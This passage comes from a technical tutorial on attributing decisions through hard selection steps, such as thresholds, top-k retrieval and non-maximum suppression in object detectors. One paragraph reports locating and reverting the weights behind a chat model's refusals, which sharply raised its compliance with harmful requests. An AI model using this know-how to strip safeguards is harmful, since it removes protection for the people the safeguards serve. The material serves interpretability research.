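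### The temperature of a sigmoid

The simplest substitute for a threshold is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

h(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − τ)/T))

Here τ is the cut-off, as before, and T is the temperature, which controls how gradual the rise is. As T approaches zero, the curve approaches the hard threshold. Its slope is h(1 − h)/T. For a score 0.2 above the cut-off, this gives:

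| Temperature | Soft output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0000002 |

The attribution therefore depends on the temperature, a setting that the real system does not have. The deployed threshold outputs 1 in all three cases and provides no basis for choosing one temperature over another.

If the inputs affect the output only through this one score, changing the temperature multiplies all their gradients by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. With two thresholds, the ranking can change. Suppose a second score is 0.02 above its own cut-off. At temperature 1, its slope is about the same as the first score's, but at 0.01 it is about 50 million times as large. The ranking can also change when a word in a query affects both which documents a retriever selects and how the language model processes the question, because the temperature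 determines how much the retrieval path contributes to the word's gradient.

Integrated gradients is less sensitive to the temperature. If the score rises from a baseline of 0 to 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5, the attributions sum to 0.17 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at 0.01. A low temperature recovers the full change, as long as the integration steps are fine enough to sample the steep part of the ramp. How that change is divided among the inputs still depends on the path and the ramp's shape.

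The slope does have an exact meaning in a system that adds random noise to each score. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) shows that a sigmoid gives the probability that a value plus noise from a logistic distribution is positive. If the system's noise has this distribution, with a spread set by T, the slope is how fast the pass rate changes as the score changes.

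### Relaxed top-k

A similar substitute exists for top-k selection. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use a version that gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1:

wᵢ = σ(sᵢ/T + c)

where σ is the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the software chooses c so that the weights add up to k. (They leave T at 1.) In the bridge example, with scores of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.64 and k = 2, the weights are:

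| Temperature | Document A | Document B | Document C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, document C counts almost as much as the two documents the retriever selected. The gradients can also mislead. At temperature 0.1, raising C's score lowers A's weight by 0.64 per unit of score and B's by 0.76. In the hard system, C would displace only B, once C's score passed 0.79.

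A smooth selection step can give a document a weight of 0.42, but a language model cannot read text at a fractional weight. *CLaRa* (2025), a method for training a retriever and a language model together, avoids this problem by compressing documents into vectors, which can be mixed in any proportion. Other relaxations are meant for systems that work with scores throughout. For example, *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) introduces one for training recommendation cascades, in which successive models narrow down a large pool of items.

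### Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator uses the hard choice to compute the output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. In code, this takes one line:

output = hard + soft − stopgrad(soft)

The software treats the argument of stopgrad as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in value, so the output is the hard choice, but the gradient comes from the soft choice. Bengio and colleagues introduced the simplest form, which treats the derivative of the hard step as 1, to train gates that save computation by switching off large parts of a network. *CLaRa* applies the same idea to top-k retrieval, and *Re³Rank* (2026) applies it to sampled tokens in a system that reorders search results.

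The output is now correct, but the gradient can still be wrong. Suppose the rest of the system computes f(h) = h² from a gate h that is either 0 or 1. Opening the gate raises the output from 0 to 1. The estimator instead uses the slope of f at the current value, which is 2 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. An analyst would therefore credit the gate with either twice its effect or none of it.

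*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains this as a first-order approximation, which extends a straight line from the chosen option to estimate what the other options would have produced. ReinMax, a refinement, averages the slopes at both ends, which gives the correct answer of 1 in this example. But in one of the paper's trained models, ReinMax's estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

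Despite the bias, these gradients often work well in training. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that they were effective across its applications. This is good evidence that the errors did not stop the optimisation from working, but weak evidence that any individual gradient was accurate.

### Gumbel-softmax

For a system that samples one option from several, the Gumbel-max trick described earlier adds random noise gᵢ to each log-probability and takes the largest sum. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace that last step with a softmax, which turns the sums into positive weights that add up to 1:

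yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and receive equal noise, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature keeps the blend close to a real choice but makes the gradients vary more from sample to sample. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found a good balance at 0.5, where the weights in this example would be 0.69 and 0.31. This compromise is sensible for training, but the rejected option still makes up almost a third of the blend.

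Jang and colleagues trained image models with this method and restored the hard choices for evaluation. On handwritten digits, a model with categorical variables reached a test loss of 101.5, compared with 110.6 for the score-function estimator described below (lower is better). When used as an explanation, the gradient describes the blended system. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), the estimator is unbiased for the average output of the blended system but biased for that of the real one. Fixing the noise makes individual runs comparable but does not remove this bias.

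### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs no smooth substitute. If a system samples a choice z with probability p(z), and f(z) is the resulting output, then

gradient of the average output = average of f(z) × gradient of log p(z).

The system makes real choices, and the method only differentiates their probabilities, so the rest of the system can be a black box. For a yes-or-no choice h with probability p = σ(a), each run gives the estimate (h − p) × f(h). Bengio and colleagues prove that its average is

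p(1 − p) × (f(1) − f(0)).

This contains the actual difference between the two outputs, where the straight-through estimator would use a slope.

The drawback is high variance. Suppose the output is 101 for yes and 100 for no, each with probability ½. A single run then gives an estimate of 50.5 or −50, although the correct value is 0.25. Subtracting a constant from the output leaves the average estimate unchanged, and subtracting 100.5 makes every run return 0.25. In practice, no one knows the best constant in advance. Jang and colleagues also note that the variance grows with the number of dimensions of the sampled choice.

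For a system that really samples, this estimator correctly describes average behaviour, but it does not explain any particular run. A small value also doesn't mean that the choice had little effect. If the probability of a yes is 0.99, a choice that changes the output by 1 receives a gradient of only 0.0099, because a small change in a barely alters the probability. The difference f(1) − f(0) measures how much the choice mattered, so it is worth reporting too. When there are only a few options, running the system once with each gives the exact answer without an estimator.

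A fixed threshold or top-k step does not sample, so the analyst would have to add noise first. The amount of noise would be arbitrary, like the temperature.

### Summing over retrieved documents

The original RAG model avoided a hard choice among the retrieved documents by averaging over them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, ran the language model separately with each of the top k documents and combined the results:

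p(y | x) ≈ Σ over z in the top k of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The probability of retrieving document z for question x, p(z | x), is proportional to the exponential of the document's retrieval score. Because this probability changes smoothly with the score, training could adjust the retriever's question encoder without labels showing which documents were relevant. The document index stayed fixed. On the Natural Questions dataset, training the retriever this way raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0% for the version that uses one document per answer.

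The gradient has a simple form. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum with respect to one document's retrieval score gives

p(z | x, y) − p(z | x),

which is the document's probability after seeing the answer minus its probability before. Suppose the retriever gives document A a probability of 0.6 and document B 0.4, and the model answers "1932" with probability 0.9 when it reads A and 0.1 when it reads B. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Document A accounts for 0.54 of this, or 93%, so its gradient is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33, and B's is −0.33. Document C gets nothing because it is outside the top 2. The sum smooths the weighting of the selected documents but not the selection itself.

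Another version of the model can rely on a different document for each token. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the probability of the document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* was high at the word "Sun". After the first word of each book title, the probabilities evened out across documents. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the language model knew the rest of the titles from its training. They gave the same kind of language model the start of the clue without any documents, and it completed the titles, which supports their explanation in this example.

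This model also used the sum to generate its answers, so the gradient describes the system that ran, at least for documents in the top k. The sum is less suitable for a system that puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt. Suppose one document names the designer of a bridge and another gives that person's birthplace. The model may need both to answer where the bridge's designer was born. With either document alone, it would give the correct answer a low probability, so the weighted average of those probabilities would also be low.

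Later systems have kept the training idea. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) train a retriever of software tests together with a code-writing model. Their loss combines retrieval probabilities with how much each retrieved example helps the model.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues use relaxed top-k for attribution itself. Their method learns a ranking of a language model's internal components, such as attention heads, by how much the model needs them for a task. It starts with equal scores and repeats these steps:

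1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights that add up to k, using the relaxed top-k formula.
3. Run the model with each component's activation replaced by a blend. A component with weight 0.7 contributes 70% of its normal activation and 30% of its activation on a contrasting prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

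This is a partial form of activation patching. Because k varies, the method learns one ranking that should work at every size, with smaller sets nested inside larger ones.

They tested the rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of language models and tasks. The test uses a hard choice, in which the top-ranked components run normally and patching fully replaces the rest. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over sets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that favour the wrong answer can strengthen the preference.

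Other trained variants make a hard top-k choice when the model runs. The basic hard variant uses the relaxed formula only for the gradient, which makes it a straight-through estimator. Another adds Gumbel noise when the model runs, and a third treats the derivative of the hard step as 1. The table gives average validation scores for whole components and for the connections between them.

| Method | Components | Connections |
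|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | – |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Expected gradients (random points on the path) | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Matryoshka, relaxed top-k | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Matryoshka, hard top-k | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Matryoshka, hard top-k with Gumbel noise | 1.62 | – |
| Matryoshka, hard top-k with derivative 1 | 1.70 | 6.73 |

All the learned rankings beat the gradient baselines on average. The relaxed version did slightly better than the hard one on components and slightly worse on connections, so neither is clearly preferable. The variant with a derivative of 1 was less reliable and scored no better than a random ranking on two of the 12 component tests.

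Part of the advantage comes from training the rankings on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. On a different measure, which rewards small sets that still produce the right answer, the relaxed version averaged 0.83 for connections, compared with 0.94 for integrated gradients. Choosing small values of k more often during training raised the relaxed version's average to 0.92.

In another experiment, they looked for the weights that make the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. A second model judged the chat model's sampled responses. They used a score-function method because gradients could not pass through the sampling. They then restored the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before chat training. The model's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Because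 they actually swapped the weights, this result does not depend on the accuracy of the smooth substitute.

### Checking a substitute against the hard system

A substitute needs no further defence if the deployed system is itself smooth at that point, as in the original RAG model's sum or a detector that uses a learned, differentiable replacement for NMS. If the system samples, the score-function estimator is a sound choice for questions about its average behaviour. In other cases, the analyst should test the attributions on the hard system:

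1. Compute the attributions at several temperatures, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the ranking changes, the temperature is determining part of the answer.
2. Remove or replace the highest-ranked inputs one at a time in the real system, with the selection re-run, and record changes in both the selection and the output.
3. Do the same for some low-ranked and randomly chosen inputs, to find effects that the substitute missed.
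4. Compare the predicted changes with the observed ones, and see whether the ranking does better than a random order or an ordinary gradient with the selection held fixed.

For example, suppose a score is 0.2 above its cut-off, and two words contribute 0.25 and 0.15 to it. A sigmoid splits the credit between them 5 to 3 at any temperature, but in the hard system only removing the first word reverses the decision. If every word contributed less than 0.2, removing any one word would not reverse it, and the analyst would have to test groups of words.

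## Non-maximum suppression in object detectors

Object detectors usually select from candidate boxes in two steps. The first applies a score cut-off to each box separately, and the second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), compares the remaining boxes with one another. NMS makes attribution harder because a box can disappear without any change in its own score or position.

### From image to final boxes

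A detector first turns the image into a long list of candidate boxes. YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, computes 8,400 of them for a 640-by-640-pixel image, according to the company's documentation. Each candidate has four coordinates and a score for every object class. Some detectors add an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first choose a limited set of regions and then classify each one, which adds another selection step.

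Most of these candidates are duplicates or background. In *Learning non-maximum suppression*, Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) explain that a typical detector scores each box independently. Two boxes that overlap strongly contain nearly the same pixels, so they get similar scores. Training encourages this by counting any box close enough to a real object as a correct example.

The standard remedy, greedy NMS, works as follows:

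1. Discard every candidate whose score is below the score cut-off.
2. Keep the highest-scoring candidate that remains.
3. Delete every other candidate whose IoU with that box exceeds the overlap cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the candidates that the procedure has neither kept nor deleted, until none are left.

Many detectors do this separately for each class, so that a box around a rider does not delete the box around the bicycle.

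A low overlap cut-off removes more duplicates but also deletes correct boxes around neighbouring objects, while a high one leaves more duplicates. Hosang and colleagues show this on videos of crowds. With a cut-off of 0, the detector deleted every box that overlapped a surviving one, so it made few false detections but missed many people. Raising the cut-off recovered some of those people but produced more false detections.

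### A worked example

Suppose two cars partly overlap in a photograph. Candidate A fits the left car, candidate C fits the right car, and candidate B covers parts of both. Their scores are 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.60 for C. The IoU is 0.70 for A and B, 0.55 for B and C, and 0.36 for A and C. The IoU cut-off is 0.5.

NMS keeps A first. It deletes B, because 0.70 exceeds the cut-off, and leaves C, because 0.36 does not. C is then the only candidate left, so NMS keeps it too, and both cars have a box.

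If a shadow lowers A's score to 0.84 and changes nothing else, B then has the highest score, so NMS keeps B and deletes both A and C.

| | A scores 0.90 | A scores 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept first | A | B |
| Deleted | B | A and C |
| Final boxes | A and C | B |

The right car has lost its box, although C's score of 0.60 and its position are unchanged. C survived in the first case only because A deleted B before B could delete C. Whether C survives therefore depends on which of A and B scores higher, and the derivative of that outcome with respect to A's score is zero everywhere except at 0.85.

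Removing candidates from the original list gives a more useful but incomplete answer. Without A, NMS keeps B and deletes C, so A matters to C. B also replaces A as the box around the left car, which is an instance of pre-emption. Removing B changes nothing, which suggests that B is irrelevant to C even though B is the only box that could delete it. Shapley values show the roles of both A and B. C survives alone, with A, and with both A and B, but not with B alone, so A gets +½ for C's survival and B gets −½.

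These tests take little compute because NMS uses only the boxes and their scores. An analyst who has saved the candidate list can rerun NMS many times without rerunning the neural network. The program can also record which kept box caused each deletion, information that standard output omits.

### Gradients of a surviving box

Gradient methods for detectors start from a box that non-maximum suppression has already kept. *ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) computes five saliency maps for each detected object, one for the class score and one for each edge of the box. Each map colours the image's pixels by their importance to that score or edge. If a box extends too far to the right, the map for the right edge can show which pixels influenced that edge. To reduce speckle, the method adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the resulting maps.

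These gradients hold the selection fixed. In the example, they show which pixels would raise A's score of 0.90, but not why NMS kept A over B. The gradient of A's margin over B would address that, but computing it requires B's score, which NMS has removed from the output. The gradient of C's score does not account for A or B, although whether NMS keeps C depends on which of them it keeps.

Because each noisy copy passes through the whole detector, NMS may choose a different box. Gwon and Howell match boxes between copies using an IoU threshold of 0.7. A replacement box that overlaps the original closely enough counts as the same detection, so the averaged map can mix the gradients of two candidates.

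The test of the maps used COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, and included only detections that scored above 0.9. Each object's outline was divided into thirds to check whether, for example, the map for the left edge lay mainly in the left third. The reported overlap was significant for both a one-stage and a two-stage detector, though some values were low. This is reasonable evidence that the maps locate the pixels that influence each predicted edge, but the test does not involve competition between boxes.

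### D-RISE

Covering parts of the image and rerunning the detector avoids the need for gradients, but the new list of boxes may not include the original box. D-RISE, introduced by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solves this by comparing the original box with the most similar new box. It needs no access to the detector's weights.

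D-RISE describes each box j by its coordinates Lⱼ, its objectness score Oⱼ and its list of class probabilities Pⱼ. For a target box t, it does the following:

1. Make thousands of random masks. Each starts as a small grid, typically 16 by 16, in which every cell is on or off with probability ½. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the image's size and cuts out a randomly shifted part that fits the image.
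2. Multiply the image by each mask, which darkens the areas that are off, and run the detector on the result.
3. Compare every resulting box with the target, using the similarity score

   s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

4. Give mask i a weight wᵢ equal to the highest similarity among its boxes.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: H = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. The score is the product of the three factors, so a box must match in location, class and objectness to score highly. The sum H is the saliency map, in which a pixel is bright if the detector tends to find a similar box when that pixel is visible.

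For detectors without an objectness score, D-RISE drops the objectness factor from its similarity measure. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall size of the probabilities, so halving all of them would then leave the similarity unchanged, even if the halving pushed the box below the score cut-off.

### When a different box wins

D-RISE can continue when the winner changes because it takes the maximum. Suppose a mask lowers A's score from 0.90 to 0.84 and leaves B's and C's unchanged. For simplicity, assume that each score is the objectness score and that all the class probabilities match. If D-RISE receives only the final boxes, its best match for A is now B, with a similarity of 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60. If it receives all the candidates, the best match is still A.

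| Target | Weight without the mask | With the mask, all candidates | With the mask, final boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Tracking only A in the final output would have given a weight of 0, as if the detector had lost the left car. A weight of 0.60 is fairer, since B still covers much of that car. But D-RISE would also return 0.60 if A had survived with a score of 0.60, so an analyst cannot tell from the weight alone whether the original box became weaker or another box replaced it. The analyst can distinguish these cases by saving the index of the best match and the three factors of its similarity score.

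The row for C shows a bigger difference. With only the final boxes, masks that darken the left car can reduce C's weight, so pixels on the left car may look important for detecting the right one. This is correct for the whole detector, because darkening those pixels removes C. But those pixels had no effect on C's own score, which correctly stays unchanged in the version with all candidates. Using the final boxes includes re-running the selection, while using all candidates leaves it out.

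The literature is inconsistent about which list of boxes D-RISE uses. Petsiuk and colleagues define the similarity score for "proposals", which they describe as the boxes before the score cut-off and NMS. They also say the method needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, but ordinary output contains only the final boxes. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method as considering only high-confidence boxes. Since the choice can change the map, anyone publishing a D-RISE map should state which list they used.

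### How well the maps perform

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on every object that the detector YOLOv3 found in COCO's validation images. They measured how often the brightest pixel in D-RISE's saliency map lay inside the object's box or its outline. In the deletion test, they removed pixels from the image in order of importance and tracked how similar the detector's output remained to the original detection. A good ranking makes this similarity fall quickly, so lower scores are better. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and higher scores are better.

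| Method | Brightest pixel in box | Brightest pixel in outline | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73% | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52% | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 97% | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

Grad-CAM combines a layer's activations using their average gradients. D-RISE was best on every measure, although it barely beat the plain gradient on deletion. The deletion and insertion tests give D-RISE an advantage because they use its own similarity score, which includes the box's location, while the two gradient methods explained only a class probability.

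In another experiment, the researchers planted a known cause for detections by placing a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then training YOLOv3 on the altered images. At test time, moving the dot could make the detector report a fire hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. They show individual examples and an average map but do not count how often this worked.

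The main drawback of D-RISE is that it is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, though one set of runs covers all the objects in an image.

### Masks that follow the image

Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, argue that D-RISE's square grid suits some shapes poorly and needs adjusting to each object's size. Their method, D-CLOSE, divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) at five levels of detail, from 150 to 2,400 patches, and makes 800 random masks at each level. Because random masks leave some pixels visible more often than others, D-CLOSE divides each pixel's total by how much the masks exposed it. It then merges the five maps by repeated addition and multiplication, which suppresses weakly scored areas.

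On COCO with the YOLOX detector, D-CLOSE scored 90.9% on insertion and 2.7% on deletion, while D-RISE scored 81.2% and 4.3%. D-CLOSE placed 35.5% of the map's brightness inside the object's box, compared with 11.2% for D-RISE. For small objects, D-RISE placed only 0.06% inside the box, compared with 28.3% for D-CLOSE, probably because a cell of D-RISE's default grid can be larger than the object. D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 99 on the same hardware.

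Truong and colleagues also added the three changes separately. Superpixel masks alone raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 76.9 to 87.3 percentage points, and the other changes together added less than one point. Merging the maps mainly concentrated the brightness inside the boxes. D-CLOSE keeps D-RISE's similarity score and its maximum over boxes, so a change of winner is as hard to see as it is with D-RISE.

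### Searching for the important regions

A search can find important regions with less noise than random masks. Chen, Liang and colleagues divide the image into about 100 superpixels and rank them with a method called Visual Precision Search. Let g(S) be the highest value of IoU × class score among all the candidates when only the regions in S are visible. The search looks for sets with a high value of

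F(S) = g(S) + 1 − g(all regions except S).

The first term rewards regions that are enough to produce the target box, and the rest rewards regions whose removal eliminates it. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises F most. It includes low-confidence candidate boxes because an early region may raise a box's score without bringing it over the cut-off, and that increase would not guide the search if only boxes above the cut-off counted.

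Every step tests all the remaining regions, so ranking 100 regions means testing 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 sets. Each set requires two runs, one with its regions visible and one with them hidden, for a total of 10,100 runs.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce this number by not testing every region at every step. Each phase of their method has four parts:

1. Score all the remaining regions once and accept the best.
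2. Discard regions whose gain is a very small fraction of the best region's gain, and postpone the middling ones to the next phase.
3. Sort the promising regions and re-score only those in a small window at the top of the list, accepting or delaying them one by one.
4. End the phase when a re-scored gain falls too far below the current reference value.

They compared the methods on objects in COCO that Grounding DINO, a detector that takes the names of objects as text, had found correctly.

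| Method | Regions | Insertion | Deletion | Detector runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | – | 0.441 | 0.040 | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search | 50 | 0.520 | 0.038 | 2,549 |
| PhaseWin | 50 | 0.479 | 0.042 | 537 |
| Visual Precision Search | 100 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin | 100 | 0.514 | 0.041 | 2,853 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin kept 92% of the full search's insertion score with about a fifth of the runs. It beat D-RISE on insertion but was slightly worse on deletion. The saving depends on the model. For Florence-2, which writes its boxes as text and gives no confidence scores, PhaseWin needed only 14% fewer runs than the full search.

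Gu and colleagues also correct a theoretical claim by Chen, Liang and colleagues, who justified their search by treating F as submodular, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already present. If adding a region also never lowers the score, a greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. But F(S) and F(all regions except S) always add up to 2, so a region adds the same amount to S as it adds to the other regions outside S. As S grows, the set outside it shrinks, so under diminishing returns that amount could neither rise nor fall. F can therefore be submodular only if each region always adds a fixed amount, whatever else is visible. The search works well in the experiments, but the 63% guarantee does not explain why.

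None of this tests how well the search works with NMS, because Grounding DINO belongs to a family of detectors that do not use it, and Florence-2 does not use it either. With an NMS detector, an analyst would again have to decide whether to compute g from the candidates or only from the final boxes.

### Missed objects

When a detector misses an object, it outputs no box from which to compute a gradient. D-RISE can still produce a saliency map, because its target does not have to come from the detector. The analyst draws a box around the missed object and sets both its objectness and the probability of the correct class to 1. The map then shows which pixels help the detector produce a similar detection.

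Petsiuk and colleagues computed a saliency map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the backpack's straps. They suggest that the detector had picked up useful features and that the failure probably came later, for example in NMS. Truong and colleagues found a similar map for a missed bench, but suggest that the bench's features were too weak to affect the final decision. Neither paper checks its explanation against the candidate list.

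A saliency map cannot establish why a detector missed an object, because several failures can produce similar maps. The detector may have had no candidate in the right place, or one with the wrong class or a score below the cut-off. NMS may have deleted a good candidate, or a limit on the number of boxes may have excluded it. The candidate list distinguishes these cases, so it is worth checking before computing any map.

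If NMS deleted the object's box, the analyst can explain three different boxes. Take the worked example with A at 0.84, where the detector misses the right car:

| Box to explain | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The suppressed candidate, C | Which pixels support C's score? | Those behind its score of 0.60, which did not change |
| The true box of the right car | Which pixels help produce any similar box? | Those behind C if the method sees all candidates, or B if it sees only final boxes |
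| The competing winner, B | Why did B survive and delete C? | B scored 0.01 more than A |

To survive on its own score, candidate C would have to rise from 0.60 to above 0.85. Raising A's score by slightly more than 0.01 would also save C, because A would then delete B. The most useful map for this failure is therefore one of the difference between A's and B's scores, rather than one of C's score, which is the obvious choice. If A had been absent and C had scored 0.84 to B's 0.85, the difference between B's and C's scores would matter instead.

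The true box is the best target when no suitable candidate exists, or when the analyst can see only the final output. Someone must have labelled the object, so this target suits debugging on a test set better than monitoring a deployed system.

Chen, Liang and colleagues measured how often such explanations could recover a missed object. They revealed the image's regions in order of importance and counted a success if the detector at some point found the object with an IoU above 0.5 and a score above its normal cut-off. On missed objects in COCO, Visual Precision Search succeeded for 41% and D-RISE for 27%. PhaseWin later reached 44% with about a fifth of the full search's runs. On rare classes in the LVIS dataset, PhaseWin succeeded for 25% and the full search for 30%.

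These recoveries suggest that surrounding objects or background can prevent a detection that the object's own pixels would support. Because Grounding DINO has no NMS, this effect must arise inside the network. In a detector with NMS, hiding part of an image could also restore a box by lowering the score of the competing box that led NMS to delete it. The success rate would include both effects, and the analyst would need a record of the candidate boxes to separate them.

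### Softer and learned suppression

Soft-NMS, a common way to make NMS less abrupt, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It multiplies a box's score by exp(−IoU²/0.5) whenever a higher-scoring box overlaps it. In the example, C's final score is 0.46 when A starts at 0.90. When A starts at 0.84, B comes first and C ends at 0.33. This change is smaller than a deletion, but it still happens suddenly when A's score falls below B's, because the procedure depends on the order of the scores.

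Hosang and colleagues replaced the suppression rule with a neural network, GossipNet, which gives every candidate box a new score. The network compares each candidate's position, size and score with those of neighbours that overlap it with an IoU above 0.2. It repeats this over several layers, passing information between neighbours, so that one box per object can end with a high score and its duplicates with low ones. A score cut-off then removes the duplicates.

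GossipNet is trained to give high scores to boxes that are matched to real objects and low scores to all the others. To make the matches, the training program goes through the boxes in order of their new scores and tries to match each one to a real object that has no match yet. This matching is also a hard selection. It is used only during training, and the program treats it as fixed when it computes gradients.

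Across all 80 COCO classes, GossipNet reached a mean average precision (mAP, a standard measure of detection accuracy) of 24.3%, against 23.5% for greedy NMS with its cut-offs tuned on the test data. The gain was larger for people heavily hidden by others, where average precision at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 30.3% to 33.9%.

GossipNet also lets gradients capture competition between boxes. C's new score depends on the scores of A and B through the network, so its derivatives with respect to them are generally not zero. These derivatives could show that a stronger A helps C, which greedy NMS hides. Hosang and colleagues did not use the network this way, so the idea is untested. GossipNet still has two hard steps, the final score cut-off and the rule that only boxes with an IoU above 0.2 count as neighbours.

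Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection*, apply the idea to laser scans of streets. One of their methods, D2D-Rescore, computes an adjustment from all the candidates and adds it to each box's original score on the log-odds scale:

new score = original score + adjustment.

This form makes attribution easier because an analyst can see directly how much the comparison with other boxes changed the score. D2D-Rescore reached an mAP of 57.5%, compared with 56.2% for the detector's usual distance-based NMS, 53.7% for a soft version of NMS, and 58.4% for a three-dimensional version of GossipNet. The learned methods still discard candidates with a confidence below 0.1 at the start and keep only the top 300 at the end.

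Both GossipNet and D2D-Rescore use only the detector's outputs, such as boxes and scores. The detector's internal activations may contain more information about duplicates. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained an estimator to predict which boxes were errors. Adding internal features improved its identification of duplicates in all 16 conditions they tested. The activations therefore contain useful information about duplicates, but the detector may not use it when it scores boxes.

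### Detectors without NMS

Other detectors learn not to produce duplicates. DETR, the Detection Transformer introduced in 2020, has a fixed number of slots, each of which outputs either a box or "no object". During training, the program pairs each real object with exactly one slot, which learns to detect it, while the unpaired slots learn to output "no object". If two slots output boxes for the same car, training penalises one of them. The slots exchange information through attention layers, so one slot can output "no object" when another detects the same object.

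This moves the explicit comparison of overlapping boxes into training. At run time, slots compete inside the network, so an analyst can use gradients and activation patching to measure how one slot's activations affect another slot's score. But a losing slot may have a score so close to zero that its gradient is tiny, and the output does not record which slot took its place. Attribution on a single image also cannot explain why training favoured one slot over another.

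According to Osterburg and colleagues, detectors of this kind replace NMS with a simpler top-k selection at the end, and many applications then apply a score cut-off. Either step can still remove a box, but neither depends on overlap between boxes.

The YOLO family now supports detection with and without NMS. YOLOv10 removed NMS in 2024 by training two output layers, or heads, one that learns from several correct boxes per object and one that learns from exactly one. YOLO26 also has both heads, and *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the detector, presents the design without NMS as its native architecture. Ultralytics has since changed the default, and by late 2026 prediction used the head trained on several boxes per object, followed by NMS, unless the user set `nms=False`.

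| | Default | With `nms=False` |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes per object from the network | Several | One |
| Candidates passed on | 8,400 | At most 300 |
| Score cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion by overlap | Yes | No |
| mAP on COCO, smallest model | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| mAP on COCO, largest model | 57.5 | 56.9 |

Ultralytics chose the default setting for accuracy, but the other setting is faster. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the model's name whether NMS was used in a decision. The export format also matters, because some formats for small devices cannot run the NMS-free head and automatically switch to the head that uses NMS.

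A model with both heads allows a quick check on a missed object. If the object appears with `nms=False` but not with the default, NMS may have deleted it. This is only a hint, because the two heads have different weights and may score the object differently. A better test is to rerun NMS on the default head's saved candidates with a higher overlap cut-off, so that only the cut-off changes. In the worked example with A at 0.84, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 brings C back.

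## Why a document was retrieved

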